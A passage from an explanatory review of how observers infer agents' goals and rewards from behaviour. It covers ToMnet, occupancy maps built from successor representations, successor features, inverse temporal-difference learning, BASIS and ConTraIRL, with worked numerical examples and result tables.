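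In the second, harder version, the observer received between zero and ten snapshots, each showing one position and one action from a different past map. Few snapshots show an agent taking an object, so the observer has to infer where the agent was heading. Suppose there are no walls in the way and the four objects lie to the north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. An agent that steps north must want one of the two northern objects, so the probability of each rises from 0.25 to 0.5. A snapshot from another map, where the objects lie elsewhere, may distinguish between those two. If each snapshot has an even chance of ruling out each remaining wrong object, the expected number of wrong objects left falls from three to about 0.1 after five snapshots.

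ToMnet's predictions also improved with the number of snapshots. Even with no snapshots, they were better than chance, because all the agents in this population act the same way in some positions. For example, they move out of corners and take an object when it is the only one they can reach. In other positions, the predicted moves did not favour any object overall, which is correct for an agent ToMnet has not yet observed.

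In this version, the character embedding had only two numbers, so Rabinowitz and colleagues could plot it. In a plot of 100 agents, the agents clustered by favourite object, and those for which the observer had no snapshots were in the centre. The preferences were equally easy to see when the observer had trained only on next actions, without labels for the object taken.

The experiment's design helps explain that result. The objects change places from map to map, so a habit such as "usually goes north" is useless for predicting the next move. The agents all plan in the same way and differ only in their rewards. The favourite object is therefore almost the only useful information about an agent that two numbers could hold. If agents also differed in eyesight or memory, training on the action loss would favour encoding those as well, and there would be less reason to expect such a clear result.

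*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The training data showed agents of varying skill visiting coloured squares in a set order, without rewards or subgoal labels. The network learned mainly to predict the next action, though its loss also included a term for the next observation. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to identify the agent's current subgoal from the network's internal activity. The classifier assigned increasing probability to the correct subgoal as the agent's behaviour provided more evidence. Learning to predict actions can therefore be enough to produce an internal estimate of the goal, if the training data contains many situations in which the next action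 depends on that goal.

### Preference or cost

An agent may take the nearest object because it prefers that object or because moving further carries a larger penalty. To test whether ToMnet could distinguish these cases, Rabinowitz and colleagues raised the penalty for each move from 0.01 to 0.5 for 20 per cent of the agents. ToMnet now received zero to five full past episodes as input.

The change greatly affects how far an agent will go out of its way. If a favourite object is worth 1 and a nearer object is worth nothing, then with a penalty of 0.01 per move the favourite is the better choice unless it is at least 100 moves further away, which never happens within 31 steps. With a penalty of 0.5 per move, the favourite loses its advantage once it is two moves further away. Agents with the higher penalty also have favourites, but their behaviour seldom shows them.

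To work through the inference, suppose that cost-averse agents always take the nearest object, that ordinary agents always take their favourite, and that the favourite is equally likely to be any of the four. The observer sees an agent take the nearest object, which is green. A cost-averse agent was certain to do so, while an ordinary agent had a 0.25 chance of preferring green. Hence

P(cost-averse | took the nearest) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.50.

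The remaining 0.50 is the probability that the agent is an ordinary one that likes green. On a new map where green is far away, the observer should therefore predict that the agent is equally likely to take green or the nearest object. If the agent had instead made a long detour to reach green, the probability that it was cost-averse would have dropped almost to zero.

| What the agent did in the past | P(cost-averse) | P(takes green when green is far away) |
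|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Took green, the nearest object | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Took green twice, the nearest object both times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Took green, then pink, each the nearest object | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| Made a long detour to green | almost 0 | almost 1 |

Seeing the agent take green from close by a second time doesn't help the observer, because an ordinary agent that likes green and a cost-averse agent would both do that. A single episode with a different object nearest is enough to tell them apart. The choice of maps can therefore matter more than the number of episodes.

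ToMnet's predictions changed in the same direction as these figures. After one long walk to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would take orange again from any starting square on the new map. After one short walk to a green object, it predicted that the agent would generally take whatever was close by. The published maps show only the most probable object from each square, so they can't be used to check the 0.50. In the simplified calculation, green and the nearest object tie exactly wherever green is far away. Predicting the nearest object is consistent with that tie, but a small error could have determined which of the two ToMnet predicted.

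The 0.50 also depends on the share of cost-averse agents in the population. If that share were 5 per cent instead of 20, the same short walk to green would raise the probability to only 0.17. ToMnet had to learn the 20 per cent figure from the training examples.

Infants reason about effort in a similar way. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes earlier findings that ten-month-olds infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it will make, such as how steep a hill it will climb. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, turned that experiment into a test for machines. In its 3D animations, an agent crosses a medium obstacle to reach one object but gives up at a high one. To reach another object, it crosses a low obstacle but gives up at a medium one. Both objects then appear together, and the observer should be more surprised if the agent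 chooses the object it made less effort to reach.

Shu and colleagues tested an extended version of ToMnet that predicted the agent's path. It ranked the two endings correctly in 89 per cent of pairs when the training set included both of the test's layouts, slightly better than the 87 per cent of a typical human viewer. When they left one layout out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. An inverse planner with a built-in physics simulator scored 95 per cent and 94 per cent in the same two conditions. The comparison disadvantages the learned model, which had only 1,920 training trials, whereas the original ToMnet had millions. Even so, the drop on an unfamiliar layout suggests that the 89 per cent did not reflect an understanding of costs and rewards.

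In a simpler test from the same benchmark, the agent just prefers one object to another. The network scored 100 per cent in the two layouts where the less-liked object stood behind the harder obstacle, but 57 and 67 per cent in the other two, where both objects were equally hard to reach. Shu and colleagues explain that in the first two layouts the agent always moved away from the harder obstacle, so the network could use the obstacle as a cue and ignore the agent's earlier choices.

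### How a good action score misleads

Predictors of single moves can use an even simpler shortcut: always predict that the agent will repeat its last move. On the first map of the small grid, the agent moves east four times and then north twice. The shortcut correctly predicts four of the five moves after the first, failing only at the turn, so it is 80 per cent accurate without using the goal or the locations of the objects.

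In imitation learning this is known as the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how giving an imitator past observations lowers its loss on held-out demonstrations but makes it perform badly when it has to act. The network can recover past actions from the observations even if it doesn't receive those actions as input. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a driving system that keeps going when a pedestrian appears, because the car had kept going in most frames of the training data. The fault becomes visible when the car brakes late, but an observer only predicts and never acts, so a good prediction score can hide the same fault.

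ToMnet's own results give slight evidence of this. The losses below come from the experiment with neural-network agents, but they are for new episodes of the agents used in training.

| What the observer used besides the current state | Next action | Objects taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| The current episode so far | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Past episodes | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The current path and the past episodes lower the action loss by about the same amount, but the past episodes lower the object loss by 0.15 and the current path by only 0.02. The observer that saw past episodes therefore had a much better idea of what the agents liked, which can't be seen from the action loss alone. The two observers' action losses differed clearly only on unfamiliar agents.

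Action prediction is the right target when the immediate future matters most, as when a robot shares a narrow passage with a person. Its accuracy falls quickly over longer sequences. Chung and colleagues trained predictors on agents that solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For one of the agents, a predictor given only the current state and action correctly predicted all of the next five actions 40 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would be about 83 per cent accurate per action.

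When the aim is to learn what an agent wants, and the candidate objects are known, the object it will take is a better prediction target than its next action. A model can usually learn to predict both, as ToMnet did with equal weight on each loss. It helps to report the two scores separately, and to report the object score at several points in the episode, because the object becomes easier to predict as the agent approaches it. Doering and colleagues trained an observer with belief and preference labels, and it picked the right destination 32 per cent of the time after two-fifths of the walk and 41 per cent after three-fifths. Always choosing the place that the person had visited most often was right 12 per cent of the time.

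A designer who has no list of objects can define an event to predict instead, but the event has to matter to the agent. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. For two kinds of agent that don't plan explicitly, access to the agent's internal activity improved forecasts of its actions but not of this event. They think this is probably because the blue square didn't affect the reward, so the agents had no need to represent it. An observer who predicted such an event well would still learn little about the agent's goal.

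If only actions are available, the most informative states are those where different goals call for different moves. A score averaged over whole episodes obscures performance in these states because it also includes many steps along corridors and straight lines. Turns are often such states, as Nguyen and colleagues' comparison suggested, and they are easy to score separately. The rule "repeat the last move" is a good baseline because it is always wrong on turns.

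## Predicting where the agent will go: the successor representation

ToMnet's third output predicts where the agent will spend the rest of the episode. The other two outputs predict the agent's next action and which objects it will take, but not its route beyond the next move. The third output is an occupancy map, with one number for each of the grid's 121 squares. A higher number means the agent is predicted to spend more time on that square or to reach it sooner.

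### Counting discounted visits

Dayan (1993) introduced the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that a learning agent should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. Two squares on opposite sides of a wall are close together, but an agent on one may have to walk a long way to reach whatever lies just beyond the other.

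The successor representation of a state s is a list with an entry for every state s′. For an agent with a fixed policy, the entry is

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s],

where the sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and I is 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. A visit counts for 1 if it happens now, γ if it happens after one move, and γ² after two.

An agent walks along a corridor of three squares, from A to B to C, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the list for A is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. The list for B is 0, 1 and 0.9. The list for A equals a 1 for A plus 0.9 times the list for B, so an agent can improve its list for one square using its current list for the next, without waiting for the episode to end. This is temporal-difference learning, the technique named in Dayan's title.

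If T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the policy, all the lists together form the matrix

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is now the identity matrix. The original matrix in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* has no discount factor. The sum stays finite there because every path eventually ends.

### The version that ToMnet predicts

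Rabinowitz and colleagues work from complete recorded episodes, so they can compute the target directly. If the query comes at time t and the episode ends at time T, the target for square s is

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ γ^Δt I(s_{t+Δt} = s),

where Δt runs from 0 to T − t, and Z is whatever number makes the entries add up to one. In the corridor with γ = 0.5, the visits count for 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Z is their sum, 1.75, and the target is (0.57, 0.29, 0.14).

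Because the entries add up to one, the network can treat the occupancy map as a probability distribution over squares. It produces three maps at once, for discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and the loss is the cross-entropy between prediction and target:

L_map = −Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) log ŜR_γ(s),

where ŜR is the predicted map.

Even a perfect forecast has a positive loss, because the target is spread over several squares. In the corridor it covers three, and the minimum loss is 0.96 for γ = 0.5 and about 1.10 for each of the other values of γ. Longer paths have higher minimums. ToMnet's best loss for places visited, 2.04 on the neural-network agents, includes an unknown minimum, so it is mainly useful for comparing observers.

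When an agent's route varies from one episode to the next, the loss is lowest if the network predicts the average of the resulting maps. If an agent turns left at a fork half the time, the predicted map should give the two branches equal weight. The prediction should be the same for an agent that always turns the same way if the observer doesn't yet know which way that is. A divided map can therefore reflect randomness in the agent or ignorance in the observer, and we can't distinguish the two from the map alone.

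### How far ahead each map looks

The discount factor in the target is a setting in the observer's training that determines how far ahead the observer must predict. It need not match the agent's own discount factor, and the agents in the planning experiments did not discount at all.

| γ | Target in the corridor (A, B, C) | Weight of a visit ten moves ahead | Share of a 31-move path's map on its first four squares |
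|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.001 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.90 | 14% |

With γ = 0.5, an observer that predicts the next three moves correctly has nearly the whole map right. With γ = 0.99, it must predict the rest of the route, up to the limit of 31 moves for the planning agents or 51 for the neural-network agents. But the map for γ = 0.99 contains almost no information about the order in which the agent visits places, so an agent walking the corridor backwards, from C to A, would produce nearly the same map. Training the observer to predict a short-horizon map as well supplies the missing information about order.

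The observer also gains more from knowing the goal when the horizon is long. On the small grid with the green and pink objects, suppose an agent heading for green goes two steps east and one south, while an agent heading for pink takes the six-move route. Both routes share their first three squares, counting the start. These squares account for 88 per cent of the pink agent's map at γ = 0.5 but only 44 per cent at γ = 0.99. An observer that assigns equal probability to the two goals minimises its expected loss by averaging the two maps. Its expected loss still exceeds that of an observer that knows the goal, by 0.06 at γ = 0.5, 0.25 at γ = 0.9 and 0.30 at γ = 0.99. Inferring the agent's goal therefore lowers the network's loss much more when it predicts long-horizon maps.

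### From visits to value

Reinforcement learning researchers use the successor representation mainly because it turns rewards into values with a single multiplication:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward for being in s′ and the sum runs over all states. If only C pays, and pays 1, the value at A with γ = 0.9 is 0.81. If B then starts to charge a toll of 0.1, the value drops to 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72, and no one has to simulate the walk again. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of the subject, start counting at the next state instead of the current one. Their convention would give C an entry of 0.9 and A a value of 0.9 before the toll.

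ToMnet's maps don't allow this calculation directly, because dividing by Z discards the total. When episodes never end, the value can still be recovered because Z is always 1/(1 − γ). Carvalho and colleagues do this by multiplying the average reward under the normalised map by that constant. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include the factor 1 − γ in the definition of the return, so the return equals the average reward.

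ToMnet's episodes are finite, so Z depends on their length. At γ = 0.9, Z is 2.71 for a corridor of three squares and 4.69 for one of six. If each corridor has a reward of 1 at the far end, their values are 0.81 and 0.59, but the normalised entries for the end squares are 0.30 and 0.13. Reading those entries as values would make the longer corridor seem less than half as good as the shorter one, when it is nearly three-quarters as good. If an agent follows a fixed route and never returns to its starting square, that square's entry is exactly 1/Z, so the observer can undo the normalisation by dividing the other entries by it. This no longer works exactly when the forecast averages over routes of different lengths.

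A more basic problem for goal inference is that the formula requires the rewards, which the observer doesn't have, and visits alone are a poor guide to them. In the corridor, A has the highest entry at every discount factor but is worth nothing to the agent. Taking an object ends the episode, so the square the agent most wants to reach gets only one visit, which is the last and most heavily discounted. On the small grid at γ = 0.9, the pink object's square has an entry of 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the starting square. Agents spend time in corridors to get to other places, and an agent trapped by walls spends the whole episode in a chamber it would rather leave. Inferring rewards from visits requires further assumptions, such as that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is the basis of successor features.

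### Old visits with new rewards

A successor representation describes one policy in one environment, so changing the policy can change its entries. In a small maze example from Carvalho and colleagues, a square on the shortest path to the goal has an entry of 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it takes the best route from the same starting square.

Suppose an agent walks from A to a fork and always turns right, because the right-hand room has a reward of 1 and the left-hand room has none. At γ = 0.9, the entries in its successor representation, starting from A, are 1 for A, 0.9 for the fork, 0.81 for the right-hand room and 0 for the left-hand room. The reward in the left-hand room then rises to 10. Multiplying the old entries by the new rewards and summing still gives 0.81, because the entry for the left-hand room is zero. This is the correct value of the old behaviour, but the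 old entries no longer predict where the agent will go, because a sensible agent will now turn left, which is worth 8.1.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated agents that plan with a stored successor representation. One agent wandered through a maze at random and then learned where a reward was. It found the shortest path at once because its wandering had given it useful predictions for the whole maze. When a barrier closed a route it had learned, however, it kept heading for the barrier. In another maze, it practised walking to one reward before a larger one appeared elsewhere. From one of its usual starting points, it still went to the smaller reward. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let the agent solve the tasks it had failed. An observer that forecast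 an agent's movements from a stored record of its past visits would make the same mistakes.

The second failure occurs because the stored visits still reflect the old rewards. *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps* (2019) explains that the policy was tuned to those rewards, so the stored visits include few places off the old routes. The size of the change also matters. In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) trained an agent on a 10 × 10 grid and periodically moved its start and goal. When the start and goal moved by one square, keeping the old representation helped considerably. When the goal moved to a different corner and the agent kept exploring at a fixed rate, it solved the first task but reached the 200-step limit on the next. It handled the corner changes only when it returned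 to random exploration after each one, which meant largely giving up its old policy.

A new layout is harder still. On the small grid with the objects swapped, the old occupancy map predicts that the agent will go to column 5, row 4, where green now is, which is the same mistake as replaying the recorded moves. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, still lists this as a basic limit of the more general successor features, which handle new tasks in a given environment but have workarounds only for environments that are similar enough.

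Russek and colleagues fixed the policy problem by having the agent replay 10,000 remembered moves and update its entries each time as though it would take the best next action under the new rewards. This is a form of replanning, and it needs the reward function that an observer is trying to infer.

ToMnet avoids the problem by computing a new occupancy map for each query from the layout, the character embedding and, where the observer has one, the mental-state embedding. A planner with the right reward function can work out a route on any layout, but ToMnet must have learned what such routes look like from other agents during training.

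Later models do something similar without a grid. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) presents a network that infers a hidden intention from a consecutive step of recorded behaviour and predicts the discounted distribution of future states given that intention. The recordings have no intention labels. One step provides less evidence than the full past episodes ToMnet uses, and according to *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (2026), inferring the intention poorly may offset the benefit of including it.

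### What the maps showed about different agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues used occupancy maps to compare the three species of neural-network agent: blind agents, sighted agents without memory, and sighted agents with memory. They gave ToMnet five past episodes of one agent from each species, then had it predict where each agent would go from the same starting position on the same grid. All three agents preferred the pink object.

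ToMnet predicted quite different maps for the different agents. For the blind agent, the map followed a straight line to a wall and then turned. For the sighted agent without memory, it led to objects within easy reach. For the agent with memory, it spread through the interior of the grid and towards the subgoal that the agent had to reach first. ToMnet had evidently inferred from past behaviour how each agent moves.

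The three agents shared a preference, so the differences between their maps came from eyesight and memory. The maps are therefore an unreliable guide to what the agents wanted. The blind agent's map, for example, could be misread as showing a preference for walls. This agent can't see the objects, so its preference doesn't affect its movements, and no prediction target could reveal it. The maps are also single examples, so they illustrate what ToMnet can distinguish but not how often it does so correctly.

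A related experiment shows that predicting further ahead can capture changes in behaviour that a next-action forecast misses. When an agent with a 5 × 5 field of view stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10 per cent chance that the other four objects would instantly swap places. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent's next move stayed the same, but its later path changed once it came across the objects in their new positions. ToMnet's maps correctly included this later change.

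The next action can be misleading even when the agent sees the swap. In one example, the agent's favourite object appeared directly above it, but the agent became only slightly more likely to move up. One move later it reacted strongly, and nearly all its simulated paths went straight back to the object. An observer scored only on the first move would have wrongly inferred that the agent had little preference for the object.

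### Choosing between the three targets

The table compares the targets at the starting square of the small grid, using the same two routes as before. The last column gives the expected extra loss for an observer that cannot tell whether the agent wants green or pink.

| Target | Horizon | Labels needed | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | One move | The action taken | 0 |
| Occupancy map, γ = 0.5 | A few moves | Positions | 0.06 |
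| Occupancy map, γ = 0.9 | Around ten moves | Positions | 0.25 |
| Occupancy map, γ = 0.99 | Most of the episode | Positions | 0.30 |
| Objects taken | The whole episode | A list of objects and which ones the agent took | 1.39 |

The maps together add 0.62, a little under half as much as the object forecast, and part of that loss comes from details unrelated to the goal. For example, fifteen equally short routes lead to the pink object. If an agent picks among them at random, the observer must spread its forecast over all fifteen.

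Occupancy maps are most useful when there is no list of objects to predict. They need only a record of where the agent went, which a camera or phone can supply, and they can reveal goals that the designer never thought of. If an agent wants to stand in a corner, reaches it after five moves and stays there until the 31-move limit, the corner holds 82 per cent of its map at γ = 0.99 but 3 per cent at γ = 0.5, so the long horizon is essential here. The map still doesn't show why the agent is in the corner. The agent might like the corner, or something in it, or it might be blind and stuck against the wall. Moving whatever is in the corner and generating a new forecast helps to show which explanation the observer's predictions reflect.

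## Recovering an explicit reward function from behaviour

A reward function shows how much a corner is worth to an agent that stands in it, which even a perfect occupancy map doesn't show. People can read the reward function, compare it with another agent's, or give it to a planner to work out what the agent would do in unobserved conditions.

Economists estimate reward functions largely to forecast how people would behave under policies that haven't been tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data can't show how drivers would respond to a much lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the market at other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most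 people better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A network trained only to predict purchases at the existing rate would provide no basis for that forecast.

Basic inverse reinforcement learning has to plan again for every candidate reward function and start from scratch with every agent. Successor features help with both problems.

### Shared features and individual preferences

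Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split a reward into two parts:

r(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w.

Φ(s, a) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe what happens when an agent takes action a in state s. One feature might be 1 when the agent picks up a pink object and 0 otherwise. The preference vector w has a weight for each feature, and the dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Barreto and colleagues compare w to an animal's taste for food and water, which changes with hunger and thirst while the food and water stay the same. Any reward function fits this form, since the reward itself could be one of the features. Separating features from preferences is useful when a few features can describe the rewards of many agents.

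The successor features of a state and action are the expected discounted sum of each feature from then on:

Ψ(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

With one feature per square, this is essentially the successor representation. The weights are the same at every step, so they can come outside the sum, and the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork and can't turn back after choosing. The left corridor leads to a green object, which the agent would take on its third move, and the right corridor leads to a pink one, which it would take on its sixth. The two features are "takes pink" and "takes green", and γ is 0.9.

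| Action | Ψ (pink, green) | Value if w = (0.8, 0.2) | Value if w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0, 0.81) | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Right | (0.59, 0) | 0.47 | 0.12 |

An agent with weights of 0.8 for pink and 0.2 for green should go right, and an otherwise identical agent with the opposite weights should go left. They have the same successor features Ψ here only because neither has any choices left after the fork. In general, Ψ depends on the policy, so agents that share Φ still have different Ψ.

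Having several agents' successor features also helps when rewards change. The agent that always turned right could not learn to turn left from a record of its own visits, even once the left-hand room was worth 10. Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies, evaluate them all with the new weights, and take the action with the highest value under any of them. If one stored policy turns left and reaches the room two moves later, turning left has a value of 8.1 under that policy, and the agent changes direction at once. They prove that when the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as each of the stored ones. For the method to help, the dynamics have to stay the same and at least one stored policy has to reach places that are useful under the new rewards.

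Economists had already used a similar decomposition for estimation. Rawat and Rust describe a method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993. In the version for linear rewards, the researcher first estimates how often people choose each action in each state, then computes the expected discounted features under that behaviour. Finally, the researcher fits the weights so that a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value), reproduces people's choices. The calculation otherwise needs only a correction for the random part of those choices. The method doesn't require solving a new planning problem for each candidate set of weights, but the researcher has to supply the features.

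### Inverse temporal difference learning

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, learn the features as well, from recordings that contain only states and actions. Their method, inverse temporal difference learning, works as follows:

1. Collect trajectories from several agents, with a label on each trajectory for the agent that produced it. Set up one network for Φ, which all the agents share, and a separate Ψᵏ and wᵏ for each agent k.
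2. Adjust Ψᵏ and wᵏ so that a softmax over Ψᵏ(s, a) · wᵏ gives a high probability to the actions that agent k took. The loss is the usual log loss.
3. Take a step (s, a) and the one after it (s′, a′), and adjust Φ and Ψᵏ to reduce the difference between Ψᵏ(s, a) and Φ(s, a) + γΨᵏ(s′, a′).
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the losses stop falling, then read off agent k's reward as Φ(s, a) · wᵏ.

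Step 2 alone is a form of imitation learning. It gives the agent's values, which combine what an action yields now with what it leads to later. Step 3 separates the two. Ordinary temporal-difference learning computes the discounted sums of known features, while this method uses the same equation to recover the features from their discounted sums.

With a single agent, a single feature and w = 1, Ψ is the value and Φ is the reward. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor to a pink object six moves away, and step 2 gives its first move a value of 4.72 and its second a value of 5.25. The reward for the first move is then 4.72 − 0.9 × 5.25, which is zero to within rounding. The last move has a value of 8 and nothing comes after it, so its reward is 8. The method correctly assigns all the reward to the object.

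The length of w shows how consistently the agent pursues what it wants. At the fork, a softmax agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 goes right only 58 per cent of the time, because the two values are close. With weights of 8 and 2, the direction of w is the same, so the agent wants the same things, but it goes right 96 per cent of the time.

### What the validity theorem promises

Filos and colleagues prove that if both losses reach their minimum, and the agent really does choose by a softmax over its optimal values, the recovered reward is

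r(s, a)/ν + F(s) − γF(s′),

where r is the true reward, ν measures how random the agent's choices are, and F can be any bounded function of the state. The optimal policy for the recovered reward is also optimal for the true one. The theorem therefore guarantees a reward that explains the behaviour, which is less than guaranteeing the agent's own reward.

The extra terms arise because a softmax depends only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state. Adding 1 to the value of every action on one square of the corridor doesn't change the agent's predicted behaviour, but it makes Step 3 add 1 to the reward for leaving that square and subtract 0.9 from the reward for entering it. A reader might then conclude that the agent dislikes the square, when it is indifferent to it. This kind of change to the reward, known as potential-based shaping, doesn't affect the predicted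 behaviour while the dynamics stay the same, but Rawat and Rust warn that it can when the dynamics change.

Comparing agents requires care for the same reason. F can differ between agents, so two agents with identical preferences may have different recovered rewards. If one agent's weights are twice another's, it may care twice as much or may act less randomly. Doubling a feature while halving every agent's weight on it leaves the rewards unchanged, so weights are comparable only if they belong to the same learned Φ.

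The proof also assumes that the fit is exact in every state, but real recordings cover only the states the agents visited. It assumes that all the agents face the same dynamics and that the observer knows which agent produced each trajectory. Softmax choice is probably the strongest assumption. It allows for random slips, which become rarer the more reward they lose, but not for systematic mistakes. If an agent walks past a green object because it didn't see it, the method will infer a low reward for green objects.

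### How well the recovered rewards work

Filos and colleagues tested each inferred reward function by training a new agent on it and scoring that agent with the true reward function. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The scores are averages over three runs. The roundabout environment is a traffic simulation in which the observed cars leave by different exits. The coin environment is a 7 × 7 grid with coloured coins, and FruitBot is a video game in which the agent sees only the screen image.

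| Method | Roundabout | Coin grid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temporal difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Better of two methods that copy the policy directly | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The adversarial method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from an imitator's and uses the classifier's output as a reward. Inverse temporal difference learning beat it in every environment, though only narrowly on the coin grid. In FruitBot, no method scored much more than a third of the achievable maximum, and copying behaviour did as well as inferring a reward. The new agents trained in the same kinds of environment as the demonstrators, so the scores show that the rewards can reproduce behaviour but not that they carry over to different dynamics.

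On the coin grid, the learned features were easy to interpret. One responded most to red coins, another to green and another to yellow. The input had a separate layer for each colour, which must have made those features easier to find than they would be in a camera image.

Filos and colleagues also tested how well the method predicts other drivers' actions on the roundabout, using a held-out fifth of the recordings. Plain imitation was right a little over 80 per cent of the time, and inverse temporal difference learning by itself did about the same, so splitting values into features and preferences did not improve the predictions on its own. Accuracy rose to about 95 per cent when the learner also drove its own car and received rewards for it, because this experience improved the features it shared with its model of the other drivers.

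In another experiment, the learner itself faced four tasks that differed in the signs of the rewards for red and green coins. It reached the maximum score on all of them after one episode, while an imitation method needed 100 episodes. The learner could see its own rewards, so finding w was an ordinary regression problem. An observer of another agent has no rewards to regress on, but it could first learn good features from its own rewarded experience.

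### Basis for Intentions

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) takes that approach. Its learner, BASIS, first practises a set of tasks by reinforcement learning, using the true rewards. It learns one Φ and one Ψ for all the tasks and a preference vector w for each task, and fits Φ · w directly to the rewards it receives. When it then watches a new demonstrator, it keeps Φ fixed, starts w at the average of the practice preference vectors, and adjusts w and Ψ with the same two losses as inverse temporal difference learning. If the practice tasks were relevant, it mainly has to find the short list of weights in w.

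In the fruit-picking test, the learner practised collecting red, orange and green fruit in three separate tasks. The demonstrator then showed a new mixture of 80 per cent red, 20 per cent orange and no green. In the two driving tests, the demonstrator combined target speeds, distances and lanes in a new way. Abdulhai and colleagues compared BASIS with an imitation method (IQ-Learn), an inverse reinforcement learning method, and a version of BASIS that had pre-trained on other agents' demonstrations instead of practising. Each result is an average over ten runs.

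BASIS outperformed all three with less than a third of the demonstrations they used. In fruit-picking, it predicted the true reward more accurately after 100 demonstrations than the others did after 1,000. On the highway, an agent using what BASIS had inferred kept to the preferred left lane about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for IQ-Learn. In some cases, the agent still performed well below the demonstrator. After 10,000 fruit-picking demonstrations, it scored about 25, compared with the demonstrator's 40.

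Removing either the practice or the successor features made the results worse, so both contribute. The comparison with the version pre-trained on demonstrations is harder to interpret, because that version had not learned its pre-training tasks as well when the test began.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrator. Red, orange and green fruit all had features before the test began, and the new goal was a mixture of them. If the demonstrator had wanted to stand in a corner, there might have been no feature for that goal, in which case no choice of weights could have expressed it.

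### Combining familiar goals with familiar dynamics

All these methods keep the dynamics fixed while they learn. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, vary both the dynamics and the goal. One of their environments is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The dynamics depend on whether the front leg, the back leg or both legs work, and the goal is to run or walk, forwards or backwards. The learner sees complete demonstrations of nine of the twelve combinations and has to produce a reward for the other three. For example, it has seen running forwards on one leg and running backwards on both legs, but never running forwards on both.

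ConTraIRL passes each state through two networks. The dynamics network learns to give similar vectors to states that share the same dynamics, even when the goals differ, and the goal network does the reverse. Both compare states only at the same stage of the task, such as just setting off or running at full speed. The reward for a state is then

f_d(s) · m_d + f_g(s) · m_g,

where f_d(s) and f_g(s) are the two networks' outputs, and m_d and m_g are their averages over demonstrations with the same dynamics and with the same goal, at that stage. A state earns a high reward if it looks like what experts did with those legs and like what experts did with that goal. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the networks to tell the policy's behaviour from the experts'.

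The separation worked reasonably well. A small classifier identified the goal from the goal vectors 97 per cent of the time, but identified the dynamics from the same vectors only 35 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Across four simulated bodies, ConTraIRL earned 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return on unseen combinations. When Gui and colleagues replaced the two networks with one, its return on HalfCheetah fell from 95 to 59 per cent of the expert's. With a simulated robot arm that had to feed or scratch a person while avoiding a pillar, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts, twice the rate of the best alternative in that comparison.

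These scores depend heavily on extra data. By default, the learner also receives a random fifth of the states from an expert trajectory for each target combination. The table shows returns on HalfCheetah as a share of the expert's, alongside those of SFM, which matches the expert's successor features without inferring a reward.

| Share of the expert's states supplied | ConTraIRL | SFM |
|---|---|---|
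| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.06 |

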